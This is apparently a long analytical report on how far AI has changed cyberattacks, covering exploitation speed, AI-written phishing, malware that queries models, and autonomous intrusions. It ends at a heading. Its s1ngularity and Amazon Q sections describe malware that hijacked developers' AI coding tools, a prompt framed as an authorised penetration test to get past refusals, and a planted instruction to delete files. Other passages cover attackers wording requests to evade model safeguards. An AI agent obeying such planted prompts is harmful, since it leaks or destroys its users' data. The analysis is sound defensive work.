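A container is a package that holds a program and whatever it needs to run. Companies constantly start and stop containers in the cloud, and by Microsoft's count half of them face their first exploit attempt within 5.3 hours. That figure is a median, but Microsoft's main page for the report describes its key figure on this subject as the average time before exposed cloud workloads "were attacked". A median and an average can differ a great deal. An attack in this sense also need not succeed, since the attempt may use an exploit for a program that the container doesn't run.

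Automated scanners were making attempts like these long before language models existed. A scanner works through internet addresses and tries known exploits on any system that responds, so the time before an attempt on a new container depends mostly on when the next scanner reaches it. Decoy servers still receive attempts to exploit flaws from 2017, which suggests that many people running scanners have not updated them in years. The 5.3 hours would be evidence about AI only if the time had fallen as attackers adopted AI, and even then cheaper computing could explain the drop.

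A company that starts a container with a known flaw and plans to patch it at the end of the week has probably exposed it to several attempted attacks by then.

### Storm-1175 and the 24-hour ransomware attack

The figure of 24 hours from break-in to ransomware is based on one criminal group, Storm-1175. Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (April 2026) describes how the group works. At its fastest, the group took one day, but many of its attacks took five or six. The group deploys Medusa, ransomware that its makers offer to other criminals as a service. Its attacks have heavily affected hospitals and other healthcare organisations.

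The group is also quick to exploit new flaws. A vulnerability in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, became public on 24 April 2025, and Microsoft saw Storm-1175 using it the next day. With the one day between break-in and ransomware added, a victim's files could be encrypted about two days after a flaw is published. Other attackers used the SAP flaw too, and SecurityWeek lists it among the three that attackers most often used for access in Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

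Nothing published so far shows that the group used AI. Microsoft attributes the group's speed to its use of recently disclosed vulnerabilities and its skill at finding exposed systems. Once inside, the group relies heavily on commercial remote-management programs. It also delivers the ransomware through one of them, which administrators use to install software on many machines at once. These programs are ordinary automation, and they save an attacker a great deal of work.

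Storm-1175 has also used at least three zero-days, two of them a week before disclosure. Microsoft suggests that the group has become better at developing exploits or has started buying them from someone else, and adds that earlier flaws in the same products may have helped. The group was exploiting vulnerabilities of this kind in 2023, so its record is better evidence of what practised criminals can do with conventional tools than of what AI has added. AI could still have played a part without leaving a trace.

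### The work after entry

"Days to minutes" refers to searching for credentials, moving laterally and stealing data. AI could plausibly do these tasks, because intruders spend much of their time reading unfamiliar files and deciding where to go next. An agent can read faster than a person and work around the clock.

Independent figures show a smaller change. Unit 42, the investigation arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reviewed more than 750 incidents from 2025. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* (2026) reports that the time attackers needed to get data out fell to 72 minutes, from 285 the year before. Attackers became about four times faster, but they had already needed less than five hours. If the figures describe the fastest intrusions rather than typical ones, the usual case may still take days. The article credits AI with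 the improvement, but better scripts or more experienced criminals could also explain it.

A far larger speed-up came simply from a change in how criminal groups cooperate. Kutscher reports that when one group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, so little is left to hand over.

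Meanwhile, the median time from break-in to detection in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days to 14, partly because of espionage cases with a median of 122 days. This is consistent with the faster thefts, because an intruder can copy everything they want in an hour and stay for months.

### A flaw disclosed on a Monday

Suppose the kitchen firm now pays a contractor to install updates once a month. On a Monday, the maker of its upload software discloses a new flaw and releases a patch. By Tuesday, an attacker has compared the patched and unpatched versions and built an exploit. The contractor's next visit is three weeks after the disclosure, so the firm is exposed to a working exploit for 20 days.

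The table gives the days of exposure for different speeds of attackers and defenders. CISA (2026) issued a directive to American federal agencies on 10 June, and its tightest deadline is three days, according to Garrity. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time left to fix them.

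| Exploit ready after | Patched after 3 days | Patched after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | none | 14 days |
| 1 day | 2 days | 20 days |
| 1 hour | almost 3 days | almost 21 days |

For the kitchen firm, most of the risk comes from waiting for the contractor. If AI cuts weaponisation from a week to a day, the firm's exposure grows from 14 days to 20. A further cut to an hour adds less than one day. The change is more serious for a company that patches within three days, because it no longer finishes before the exploit exists.

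To do harm, an attacker still has to find the exposed server and try the exploit. Suppose one does so on the second Thursday. He installs a small program that lets him return, so when the contractor's patch closes the hole eleven days later, he still has access. Nobody at the firm is watching for intruders, so he will have the customer files before anyone looks, whether copying them takes twenty minutes or two days. Working faster mainly gives him more time to attack another victim.

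At a company with staff who respond to alarms around the clock, the outcome can depend on how quickly an intruder works after getting in. If the staff need two hours to cut an intruder off, they stop one who takes 285 minutes to get the data out, but not one who takes 72.

If attackers knew about the flaw before that Monday, even a patch installed on the day of release could come too late. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 CVEs linked to ransomware came to light because attackers were exploiting them as zero-days.

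## Phishing messages written with AI

An attacker without a working exploit can still get in by tricking an employee into typing a password into a fake page, however well the company patches its servers. Coker reports that attackers gained initial access through phishing in 7% of incidents in Microsoft's 2025 reporting year and 23% in 2026. AI makes phishing messages cheaper and more personal, but it is much harder to establish how much of that rise AI caused.

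### What AI changes

An attacker who wants to send a firm's bookkeeper a believable invoice has to know who supplies the firm and who pays its bills. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured how long this kind of work took by hand for four targets. Research took about 23 minutes per person and writing the email another 10. Their AI tool did both for about four cents. It searched the web, usually read two to five sources, and compiled a profile of the target's work, interests and colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it described the wrong person.

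Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes attackers using models to write fluently in several languages and to imitate a company's internal messages or its suppliers' letters. Clumsy grammar used to be one of the easier signs of phishing to spot.

A model can also word every email differently. Heiding and colleagues argue that this defeats filters that look for known malicious text, but a filter can still check the sender's address and the link. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion among participants in their experiment.

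When the target of a phishing email replies, the attacker can use a model to answer. This is useful in business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses as an executive or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. Microsoft counted 10.7 million such attacks in the first quarter of 2026, according to the news site Digital Today. In 82 to 84% of them, the first email was a conversational message meant to build a relationship. A model can keep up thousands of these exchanges at once, compared with only a few for a person. But Microsoft's count doesn't show how many of the attackers used a model.

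Microsoft writes that attackers who phish by telephone (voice phishing) clone the voices of executives and disguise their own in real time. Its 2026 report measures voice phishing by whether the caller kept the victim on the line long enough to begin the deception. Many of those calls may still have failed, and a caller using an ordinary voice can also keep a victim on the line that long.

### What stays the same

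However good the message is, the attacker still needs the bookkeeper to do something, such as enter a password, approve a request for access or send money. The tools attackers use to collect what she gives away don't depend on AI.

The largest recent example is Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that criminals subscribed to. Its fake sign-in pages passed the victim's password and login code to the real site as she typed them. They then kept the session token, which shows the site that she has already signed in, so the attacker could use her account even after she changed her password. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) links the service to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. At its peak, it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked each month. Microsoft, Europol and other partners seized 330 of its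 domains in March 2026, and Digital Today reports that related email attacks fell by about 15% by the end of that month.

Attackers also use new pretexts to make the same request. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys, a sign-in method designed to resist phishing, as their cover story. After taking over an account, they arranged to keep passing its extra login check and accessed the victim's files and email.

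### From 7% to 23% of incidents

Phishing more than tripled as a share of incidents, but other social engineering fell by about half.

| Means of initial access | 2025 reporting year | 2026 reporting year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7% | 23% |
| Other social engineering | 15% | 7% |
| Both together | 22% | 30% |

Coker writes that "social engineering overall" fell to 7%. This is less than the figure for phishing alone, so the category must exclude phishing, and the two figures can be added.

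Phishing and other social engineering together rose by eight percentage points, while phishing alone rose by 16. If the whole fall in other social engineering came from analysts relabelling the same kinds of attack, relabelling would explain half of the rise in phishing. For example, an email might ask a bookkeeper to ring a support line, where someone talks her into installing a program. One analyst might file this under phishing and another under social engineering. But attackers may also have gone back to email from other tricks, in which case the change is real.

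Relabelling could explain more than half if Microsoft also moved incidents out of other categories. A break-in with a stolen password, for example, can count as phishing once someone finds out that the password was phished.

In the previous edition, Microsoft's 28% figure for phishing and social engineering does not match a table from its own investigators, which lists phishing at 6% and social engineering at 10%, or 16% together. The figures for web-facing systems also differ, with 18% in the text and 11% for the nearest category in the table, so the two sets of percentages were probably calculated from different totals. The eight-point rise does come from a single data set, but it is reliable only if analysts applied the same labels in both years.

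The investigators' table also shows phishing falling from 8% to 6% between the 2024 and 2025 reporting years, when attackers could already use capable language models. If AI caused the later jump, the way attackers used it must have changed.

As with attacks on internet-facing applications, a larger share doesn't have to mean more victims. Suppose Microsoft recorded 1,000 incidents in 2025, and 220 of them began with phishing or other social engineering. If better protection against other attacks cut the total to 733 the next year, the same 220 would make up 30%. If the total instead doubled to 2,000, a 30% share would be 600 incidents.

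The combined share of incidents in all categories other than deception and attacks on internet-facing applications fell from 63% to 46%. Coker reports that Microsoft believes attackers in earlier years got in mainly through malware on users' machines and exploit kits, which are ready-made packages of exploits. If defenders got better at stopping those, phishing's share would have grown even without AI.

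Email counts are inconclusive because most phishing emails never lead to an incident. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September 2026, but that was after the reporting year ended.

### How an analyst could tell that AI wrote a message

Coker considers the rise in phishing "likely partly" due to generative AI. Microsoft similarly suggested in 2025 that a 32% rise in attacks on accounts might reflect more convincing AI-written lures. But the same edition reports that more than 97% of such attacks were attempts to guess passwords, which require no message, so lures can't have accounted for much of that rise.

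The text of an email is poor evidence of who wrote it. Good grammar and a relevant detail are what a careful human swindler would aim for too. Analysts learn more from how the attacker produced the message, and the best evidence is a record of his prompts. Microsoft writes that Jasper Sleet, a North Korean group, asked AI platforms for lists of names that suited a particular culture and for matching email address formats. (Microsoft gives all North Korean groups names ending in "Sleet".)

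IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises Microsoft's findings on more than 100 PDF lures from the group Onyx Sleet. The files contained details about their targets, and their metadata showed that dozens were created within minutes. Microsoft considers it highly likely that they came from an AI platform. An ordinary script can also fill names into a template dozens of times a minute, so the timing is stronger evidence of AI use the more the text differs from file to file.

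In other cases Microsoft's evidence for the use of AI is more indirect. Between 8 and 12 June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as an AI-powered blockchain company to approach people in security, AI and recruitment, and then did the same with two more front companies. Microsoft infers that the group used AI from the speed and breadth of the work, but a larger staff could achieve the same.

Microsoft's *Protecting organizations from AI-assisted executive impersonation and invoice fraud* (2026) describes a campaign aimed at accounts departments. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reports that the attackers sent more than a million emails in early August. They posed as senior executives and told recipients to pay nearly $50,000. Below the request, they added a fake email thread in which the executive appeared to forward invoices from ServiceNow, a business software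 company. Microsoft found several indicators "consistent with AI-assisted" writing. That wording is appropriately cautious, since a person could have written one good thread and reused it in every email.

These cases show, with varying confidence, that attackers use AI to write lures, but they don't show what share of phishing AI writes. The three dated campaigns also fall in June, August and September, so they could have contributed little or nothing to the 23%.

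### Invented job applicants

Jasper Sleet and a second group, Coral Sleet, use many of the same techniques to get hired. North Korean workers apply for remote technical jobs under false names, and the employers that hire them give them access. In 2025, Microsoft was already describing their false identities and the helpers they rely on. That December, *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet’s Insider Access Campaign* (Agarwal and Jamodkar, 2025) reported that Microsoft had stopped one such campaign.

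*AI as tradecraft* describes how AI helps at each stage. Jasper Sleet uses a model to pick out the required skills from job advertisements, then creates an applicant persona to match. It uses the Faceswap application to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for their CVs. During interviews, the workers use voice-changing software to hide their accents. After they are hired, AI helps them answer colleagues' emails, translate documents and write code they might not be able to write themselves.

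This low-effort method also leaves traces. Microsoft found CVs for different people that used the same portrait with different backgrounds. A recruiter who sees only one of these CVs has no reason to be suspicious, but someone who can compare applications across many companies has a good chance of noticing the repeated portrait.

Coral Sleet has automated more of its work, using AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test the malware that its lures deliver. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) examines how far each group has adopted AI. IntelFusions reports that Microsoft puts Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jade Sleet at the top of a four-stage scale because they use AI throughout their work, but that Microsoft judges that people still direct the operations.

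Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). The tally roughly doubled in a year. CJ Moses, an Amazon security executive, said applicants were using AI to make false work histories harder to spot. If so, the count may miss more attempts than it used to, though Amazon may also have become better at detecting them.

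Someone hired under an invented identity signs in with an account the employer created. Telemetry would show a normal login, so these cases may not appear in the phishing figures.

### Where the 54% click rate comes from

According to SC Media's summary, Microsoft's 2025 report said that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-generated phishing emails, compared with 12% for conventional ones, and that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match the experiment that Heiding and colleagues ran in late 2024. That experiment used GPT-4o for research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing, both of which are now several generations old.

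The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and field of work, and they expected targeted marketing emails. Nobody told them that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

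| Group | What participants received | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | one adapted spam email | 12% |
| Human experts | one email advertising research jobs in many fields | 54% |
| AI alone | a separate email for each person, based on an AI-written profile | 54% |
| AI with human checks | the same, with corrections where needed | 56% |

The human experts did as well as the AI, so the difference between 12% and 54% mostly measures the effect of a relevant offer, such as a research job for a student, compared with adapted spam. It can't measure the effect of having AI write the email. AI added the ability to produce a relevant email for each person without human work.

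The control email is also a weak stand-in for ordinary phishing, because email programs blocked the spam the researchers first tried and they toned it down until it got through. Judging by the percentages, three of 26 people clicked in this group, and 14 of 26 in the group sent emails written by AI alone. With groups this small, the true click rates could plausibly be 4% to 29% for the control email and 35% to 71% for the AI emails. The AI emails very probably drew more clicks than the control, but "4.5 times" is far too precise.

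The claim of 50 times the profit depends on further assumptions. In the researchers' table of hourly earnings, handwritten emails make money in only one case, where they earn $6.10 an hour and AI emails earn $338.60. That case assumes Russian wages and a 7.9% chance that a click pays off. The researchers took that rate from food and drink marketing because they had no credible figure for phishing. They also left out the time an attacker needs to turn a click into money.

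In April 2026 Microsoft repeated the click rates as something "we are seeing" when attackers build AI into phishing operations, although they came from an experiment on 101 volunteers, not from real attacks. Microsoft also called the rise from 12% to 54% a 450% increase, but it is a 350% increase, as Heiding and colleagues wrote. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their study, appeared in June with the same participants and rates, so it doesn't count as a second trial.

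### Newer trials

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much larger trial, testing AI-written phishing on 7,700 people (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) gives the exact number as 7,741, all employees of the technical university in Braunschweig, Germany. The researchers started with only email addresses. Their program searched for each address and collected public information about the person's job, activities and interests.

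Personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to Phishing Tackle, a company that sells anti-phishing training. The effect is smaller than in the 2024 experiment but more convincing, because the sample was more than 70 times as large and the program didn't need participants to state their field of work. Both studies mainly measure the effect of personalisation. Personalising 7,741 emails by hand, at 34 minutes each, would take one person more than two years of full-time work, while using the program costs about $230.

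*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) helps explain why personalisation works. In the study, people rated 35 emails written by a model, but their clicks were not measured. The more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they found it, with a correlation of −0.49. The correlation between sender credibility and suspicion was nearly as strong, at −0.44.

### A million emails

AI can help an attacker by getting more people to click or by making each message cheaper. The two effects can be compared using an example in which an attacker sends a million generic emails and 1% of them lead to a click. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a successful phish brings in $136 and, in their middle case, that 2.35% of clicks succeed, so a click is worth about $3.20. They put the cost of sending at one cent per email, because spam filters force attackers to keep buying new domains.

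Suppose personalisation triples clicks, roughly as in the Braunschweig trial, and costs three cents with AI. Doing it by hand takes 34 minutes, which costs $3.10 at the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use.

| Mailing | Cost per email | Clicks | Income | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1 cent | 10,000 | $32,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 profit |
| Generic, sent for nothing | none | 10,000 | $32,000 | none | $32,000 profit |
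| Personalised by AI | 4 cents | 30,000 | $96,000 | $40,000 | $56,000 profit |
| Personalised by hand | $3.11 | 30,000 | $96,000 | $3.11 million | $3.01 million loss |

This attacker gains more from the higher click rate than from cheaper emails. Generic emails are already so cheap that making them free would add only $10,000 to his profit, while AI personalisation adds $34,000 even though it quadruples his costs. But he can afford personalisation only because AI has cut its price from about three dollars per email to three cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool would cost about $16,000. The attacker would earn that back with the first mailing.

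The advantage disappears if few people click or few clicks succeed. If fewer than about 0.47% of the generic emails led to a click, tripling that rate would bring in less than the extra $30,000 it costs. If only 0.6% of clicks succeeded, the lowest rate Heiding and colleagues consider, both mailings would lose money and the personalised one would lose more.

An attacker who emails ten finance directors asking each for $50,000 gains little from the time AI saves. He can research and write all ten emails by hand in less than six hours, and he needs only one director to pay.

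## Malware written or steered with AI

An attacker who has stolen a password or exploited a server usually needs malware to keep access, search for files or encrypt them. People use the term "AI malware" for three things. A person may have written the program with a model's help, in which case the finished program contains no AI. The program may send requests to a model while it runs and act on the answers. Or it may take over an AI tool that the victim has installed.

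Defenders have to look for different things in each case. AI-written malware can look like any other malware. A program that consults a model has to connect to it, often over the internet. A hijacked AI tool may be software that the victim's company has approved.

### Code written with a model's help

Coker reports that attackers frequently use AI tools to generate custom malware. In *AI as tradecraft*, Microsoft says AI speeds up work that people still direct, such as fixing errors in malware, adapting it to new systems or rewriting it in another programming language. In April, Microsoft wrote that attackers "vibe code malware", meaning they describe what they want and let a model write it. None of these accounts measures how much malware is written by AI.

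Microsoft's main example is the North Korean group Coral Sleet, which used AI coding tools to write and rework parts of its malware and worded its requests to get around a model's safeguards. The code, including a sample of the OtterCookie malware, used green ticks to mark successful requests and red crosses to mark errors. One comment read "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". Microsoft lists other signs of AI authorship, including long names that restate what the code obviously does, unnecessary layers of structure, and different names for the same thing.

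### Why these signs are weak evidence

People also put emojis and chatty comments in their scripts. Honest programmers now write much of their code with AI, so an attacker who copies from a public project may copy AI-written comments too. The style may show that a model wrote certain lines, but not that the attacker asked for them or that the model wrote the harmful part.

The signs are also easy to remove. Compiling a program normally strips out the comments, and an attacker can delete the emojis. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the code, and a count based on them will miss an unknown number of AI-written programs.

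In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described CANFAIL, malware that hackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Parts of its code did nothing, and comments in the code marked them as unused. These comments are hard to explain unless a model wrote them, because a person who adds filler to disguise malware has little reason to label it, while a model asked to write filler might well explain it. LONGSTREAM, another program used in attacks on Ukraine, contained 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight saving setting, apparently to make the code look harmless.

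As with phishing emails, an attacker's prompts are better evidence of AI use than the style of what he writes. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected from attackers' own machines. Such logs can show what attackers asked for, but they come only from attackers whose machines researchers could see into, and those attackers may be less careful than the rest.

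### Programs that consult a model while running

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the Russian state group APT28 using a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had observed querying a language model in a live operation.

PROMPTSTEAL is disguised as an image generator. While the victim uses it, the program prompts a model on Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, to write Windows commands. In separate prompts, it requests commands that collect information about the computer and commands that copy documents from the user's folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers.

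Most of the other known programs of this kind seem to have had little or no use outside testing.

| Program | What it asks a model for | Use outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | commands to collect system information and documents | yes, against Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | new versions of its own code | none known; it was unfinished |
| PROMPTLOCK | scripts to search, steal and encrypt files | none; it was an academic project |
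| HONESTCUE | code to download and start more malware | probably none |
| PROMPTSPY | where to tap or swipe on an Android phone | unclear; Google found no copies in its app store |

One version of PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's whole code every hour. But in samples Google examined, the author had switched off the function that updates the program, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that HONESTCUE appears to be the work of one person or a small group.

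In November 2025, Google announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", but the five programs it listed support only a narrower claim. Attackers had used three of them in real operations, and of those, only PROMPTSTEAL queried a model over the internet. FRUITSHELL contained prompts meant to mislead AI security products, and the third program used AI tools already on the victim's machine. By February 2026, Google was writing that such experiments had not produced "revolutionary paradigm shifts".

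*The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, from the cloud security company Wiz, questions whether these programs need a model at all. It argues that attackers could have generated the code in advance, tested it and packed it into the malware. A program that queries a model during the attack may get a faulty answer or a refusal. It also leaves a record with the AI provider, which can cut off access. This criticism fits PROMPTSTEAL well, because an attacker could prepare answers to its known requests in advance for any Windows computer.

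It fits PROMPTSPY less well. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and follows the instructions it gets back on where to tap or swipe. It used this to pin itself in the list of recent apps so that it would keep running. Menus differ between phones, so an attacker who wrote fixed instructions would have to know each layout beforehand. A model is most useful to attackers when they can't predict what their program will find.

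Google can shut down accounts that abuse Gemini, but an attacker can run an open model on his own server, where no provider sees the requests. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's team is closely watching PROMPTSTEAL's use of an open-source model. PROMPTSTEAL still relied on a provider, Hugging Face, probably using stolen access tokens.

### s1ngularity and the victims' own AI tools

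On 26 August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a widely used set of tools for building software, appeared in a public library of code packages. An attacker had stolen a token and used it to publish them under the name of Nx's makers. Microsoft's summary for security chiefs says this malware, known as s1ngularity, hijacked installed AI command-line tools to search for secrets. Microsoft puts the leak at about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files across 225 victims.

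Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that once a developer installed the package, ordinary code in the malware collected access tokens for GitHub and the package library. The malware then looked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, which take typed instructions and can read files on the computer. If it found one, it told the tool to list files that might hold secrets, such as settings files or cryptocurrency wallets. It published what it collected in new public repositories under the victim's GitHub account.

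Microsoft's figures of 2,000 secrets and 225 victims cover different groups of users. The secrets come from the whole first phase of the attack, which exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, while the victims are only the users whose files leaked. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files, equal to less than 5% of the 2,000. Microsoft's figures imply about nine secrets per victim, but the AI search produced fewer than one for every two victims.

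GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found a similar number of secrets (2,349), as well as 1,346 repositories, according to *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack*.

The AI search worked in under a quarter of cases. Only about half of the victims had any of the three tools, and some of those tools lacked credit or a valid login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because its default settings kept it inside one folder. In many other cases, a tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attacker tried three prompts during the attack. One described the search as an authorised penetration test (a security test the owner has agreed to). Wiz links that phrase to refusals.

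The stolen GitHub tokens did more damage than the files. In a second phase, the attacker used the tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, which required only an ordinary script.

StepSecurity, a security company quoted by SecurityWeek, called s1ngularity the first known case of attackers turning developers' AI assistants into tools for this kind of attack. In a similar attempt a month earlier, described by Wiz, an attacker planted a prompt in an Amazon Q extension telling the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker got the command wrong, and Amazon said it had not run successfully on customers' systems. Google's list of AI malware also includes a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT, whose description matches s1ngularity, so the two are probably the same case.

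### Detection by fingerprint and by behaviour

A security product can compute a short string, or fingerprint, from a file's contents and compare it with the fingerprints of known malware. This is fast and rarely blocks a harmless file, but changing a single character in the malware gives it a new fingerprint. Products can also search for a distinctive piece of code, which survives small changes but may not survive a rewrite in another programming language.

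Behavioural detection monitors what a program does. Suppose the kitchen firm's attacker asks a model for five versions of his ransomware. Each has a different fingerprint, but all five must replace the customer files with scrambled ones. A product that stops any unfamiliar program from rewriting hundreds of files in a minute could catch all five, although the firm would lose some files first.

Attackers could vary their malware automatically long before language models, so fingerprints alone were already inadequate for detecting it. The number of new malicious files that Microsoft blocks each day has risen only slightly, which does not suggest a surge in AI-made variants, though the count covers only the files Microsoft caught.

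Querying a model helps malware avoid some checks but can expose it to others. HONESTCUE gets code from Gemini and compiles and runs it in memory, so that code never becomes a file on the disk with a fingerprint to check, although the program that requests it is still a file. PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewrites had to keep its Gemini access key, which would have given defenders something constant to search for. A connection to an AI service might also look suspicious on the kitchen firm's file server, but not on a laptop whose owner uses AI all day.

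Hijacked AI tools are harder to catch with behavioural detection, because a programmer's AI assistant normally reads many files. Wiz suggests that attackers may have used these tools partly because security products treat them as safe. Analysts often run a suspicious program on an isolated computer to see what it does, but they would miss this part of the attack unless that computer also had an AI tool. Companies may find it easier to control which programs can start their AI tools, and to stop those tools from acting without the user's approval, than to detect a hijacking.

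### Is AI malware overstated?

The best evidence on how much AI-enabled malware reaches real organisations comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, and found only 12 of them on computers running protection software from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Most of the rest were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions that had never reached a real organisation. McBroom (2026), who wrote the study, also says existing behavioural detection can stop AI-written code. Palo Alto Networks sells such detection, but the finding that most of the samples were tests does not help it sell a new product against AI malware.

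The 12 out of 405 is not the share of real attacks that use AI, because a sample could enter the collection only if something connected it to AI. Coral Sleet's malware might have stayed out if the group had removed the emojis and comments. The collection also includes malware that merely imitates an AI company's brand. The study is therefore good evidence that malware with visible AI features is rare in practice, but much weaker evidence about ordinary-looking malware that a model helped to write. Microsoft describes using a model to help write malware as far more established than malware that consults a model, which it called "experimental and uneven" in March.

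If a single malicious program behaves like any other and the same defences stop it, hidden AI authorship arguably makes little difference. But AI may let more people write working malware, or let an attacker replace a blocked program the same afternoon. Neither change would show up in the behaviour of one sample. A company that relies on fingerprints would notice the faster replacements first.

Some of the failures may also be temporary. A model more capable than those of August 2025 would be less likely to search the wrong folder, though it could still refuse the request, and it would not help on a computer without an AI tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had seen no breakthrough by state-backed hackers, but nine months later it subtitled its November 2026 report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

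## What makes an intrusion autonomous, and what laboratory tests show

In most of the cases so far, attackers used a language model for one job at a time, such as writing a lure or fixing malware, and did the rest themselves. Microsoft claims that AI is beginning to do the rest as well, automating attacks from end to end. An intrusion involves at least five jobs that a person or an AI agent could do: choosing the victim, supplying tools and access, choosing the next step, recovering when a step fails, and deciding to cause harm.

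### Who does each job

| Job | AI-assisted attack | AI-orchestrated intrusion | Autonomous intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | a person | a person | usually a person |
| Supplying tools and access | a person, perhaps with AI-written tools | mostly a person | a person before launch, the agent afterwards |
| Choosing the next step | a person | the agent, with a person deciding at some points | the agent |
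| Recovering from errors | a person | the agent, with help if it gets stuck | the agent |
| Deciding to cause harm | a person | a person | a person before launch, or the agent |

Suppose the kitchen firm's attacker asks a chatbot to fix a bug in his ransomware and then breaks in by hand. His attack is AI-assisted, because he uses AI for a single task. The intrusion is AI-orchestrated if an agent searches the web server for passwords and moves on to the office server, but he reads the customer files himself before deciding what to do with them. It is autonomous if he gives the agent the firm's web address and a goal, and the agent chooses and carries out every technical step from then on. The term covers only the technical work; even in an autonomous intrusion, he still picks the firm, pays for the agent and decides to demand a ransom.

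An orchestrated intrusion can be hard to distinguish from an autonomous one. An attacker who reads the agent's progress and types "continue" has made a decision, even if the agent would have carried on without him. The firm's logs would not show that decision, because they record only the commands that reached the server.

Autonomy is also separate from skill. An agent that works without human help is fully autonomous even if it never gets past the login page. OpenAI combines the two in its definition of "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target (one whose owner has closed the usual weaknesses). It also qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems without human help.

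### Automation that follows a script

Computer worms have spread between machines without a human operator since the 1980s, and the scanners that probe new cloud containers also run unattended. Both are ordinary automation, because a programmer chose the steps in advance. A script written to attack the kitchen firm might look for a password in one particular settings file and use it to sign in to the office server. If the firm keeps the password somewhere else, the script fails unless its author foresaw that and included an alternative. An agent can read the error message, check which files exist and try something else.

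A script that uses a model isn't necessarily autonomous. PROMPTSTEAL, the Russian malware disguised as an image generator, used a model to write its commands, but its developer had already decided what to request, so the model never chose the next step.

Recovering from errors matters most in long attacks, where a modest improvement in recovery can greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each works 80% of the time, and a single failure ends it. The whole attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 96% of the time and the attack succeeds about 27% of the time. A second retry raises that to about 77%. Real attempts are less independent than this, because an agent that misunderstands a step may fail it every time.

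### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft divides the move towards autonomy into three stages. From September to November 2025, AI helped to orchestrate an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. From April to June 2026, laboratories demonstrated models working through the full attack chain alone. In July 2026, increasingly complex autonomous attacks appeared in the real world, starting with the ransomware case that Sysdig named JADEPUFFER.

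The dates mark the earliest known cases, and earlier ones may have gone undetected. The dates also show little about how common such attacks are. Microsoft writes that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low.

The laboratory stage consists of tests, while the other two consist of real attacks. A test can be much harder than a real attack, so the dates don't show that criminals are about three months behind the laboratories. Breaking into one badly maintained server and encrypting its files may take an agent only a handful of steps, and an older model might manage that even if it could never finish a long test.

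### The 32-step attack

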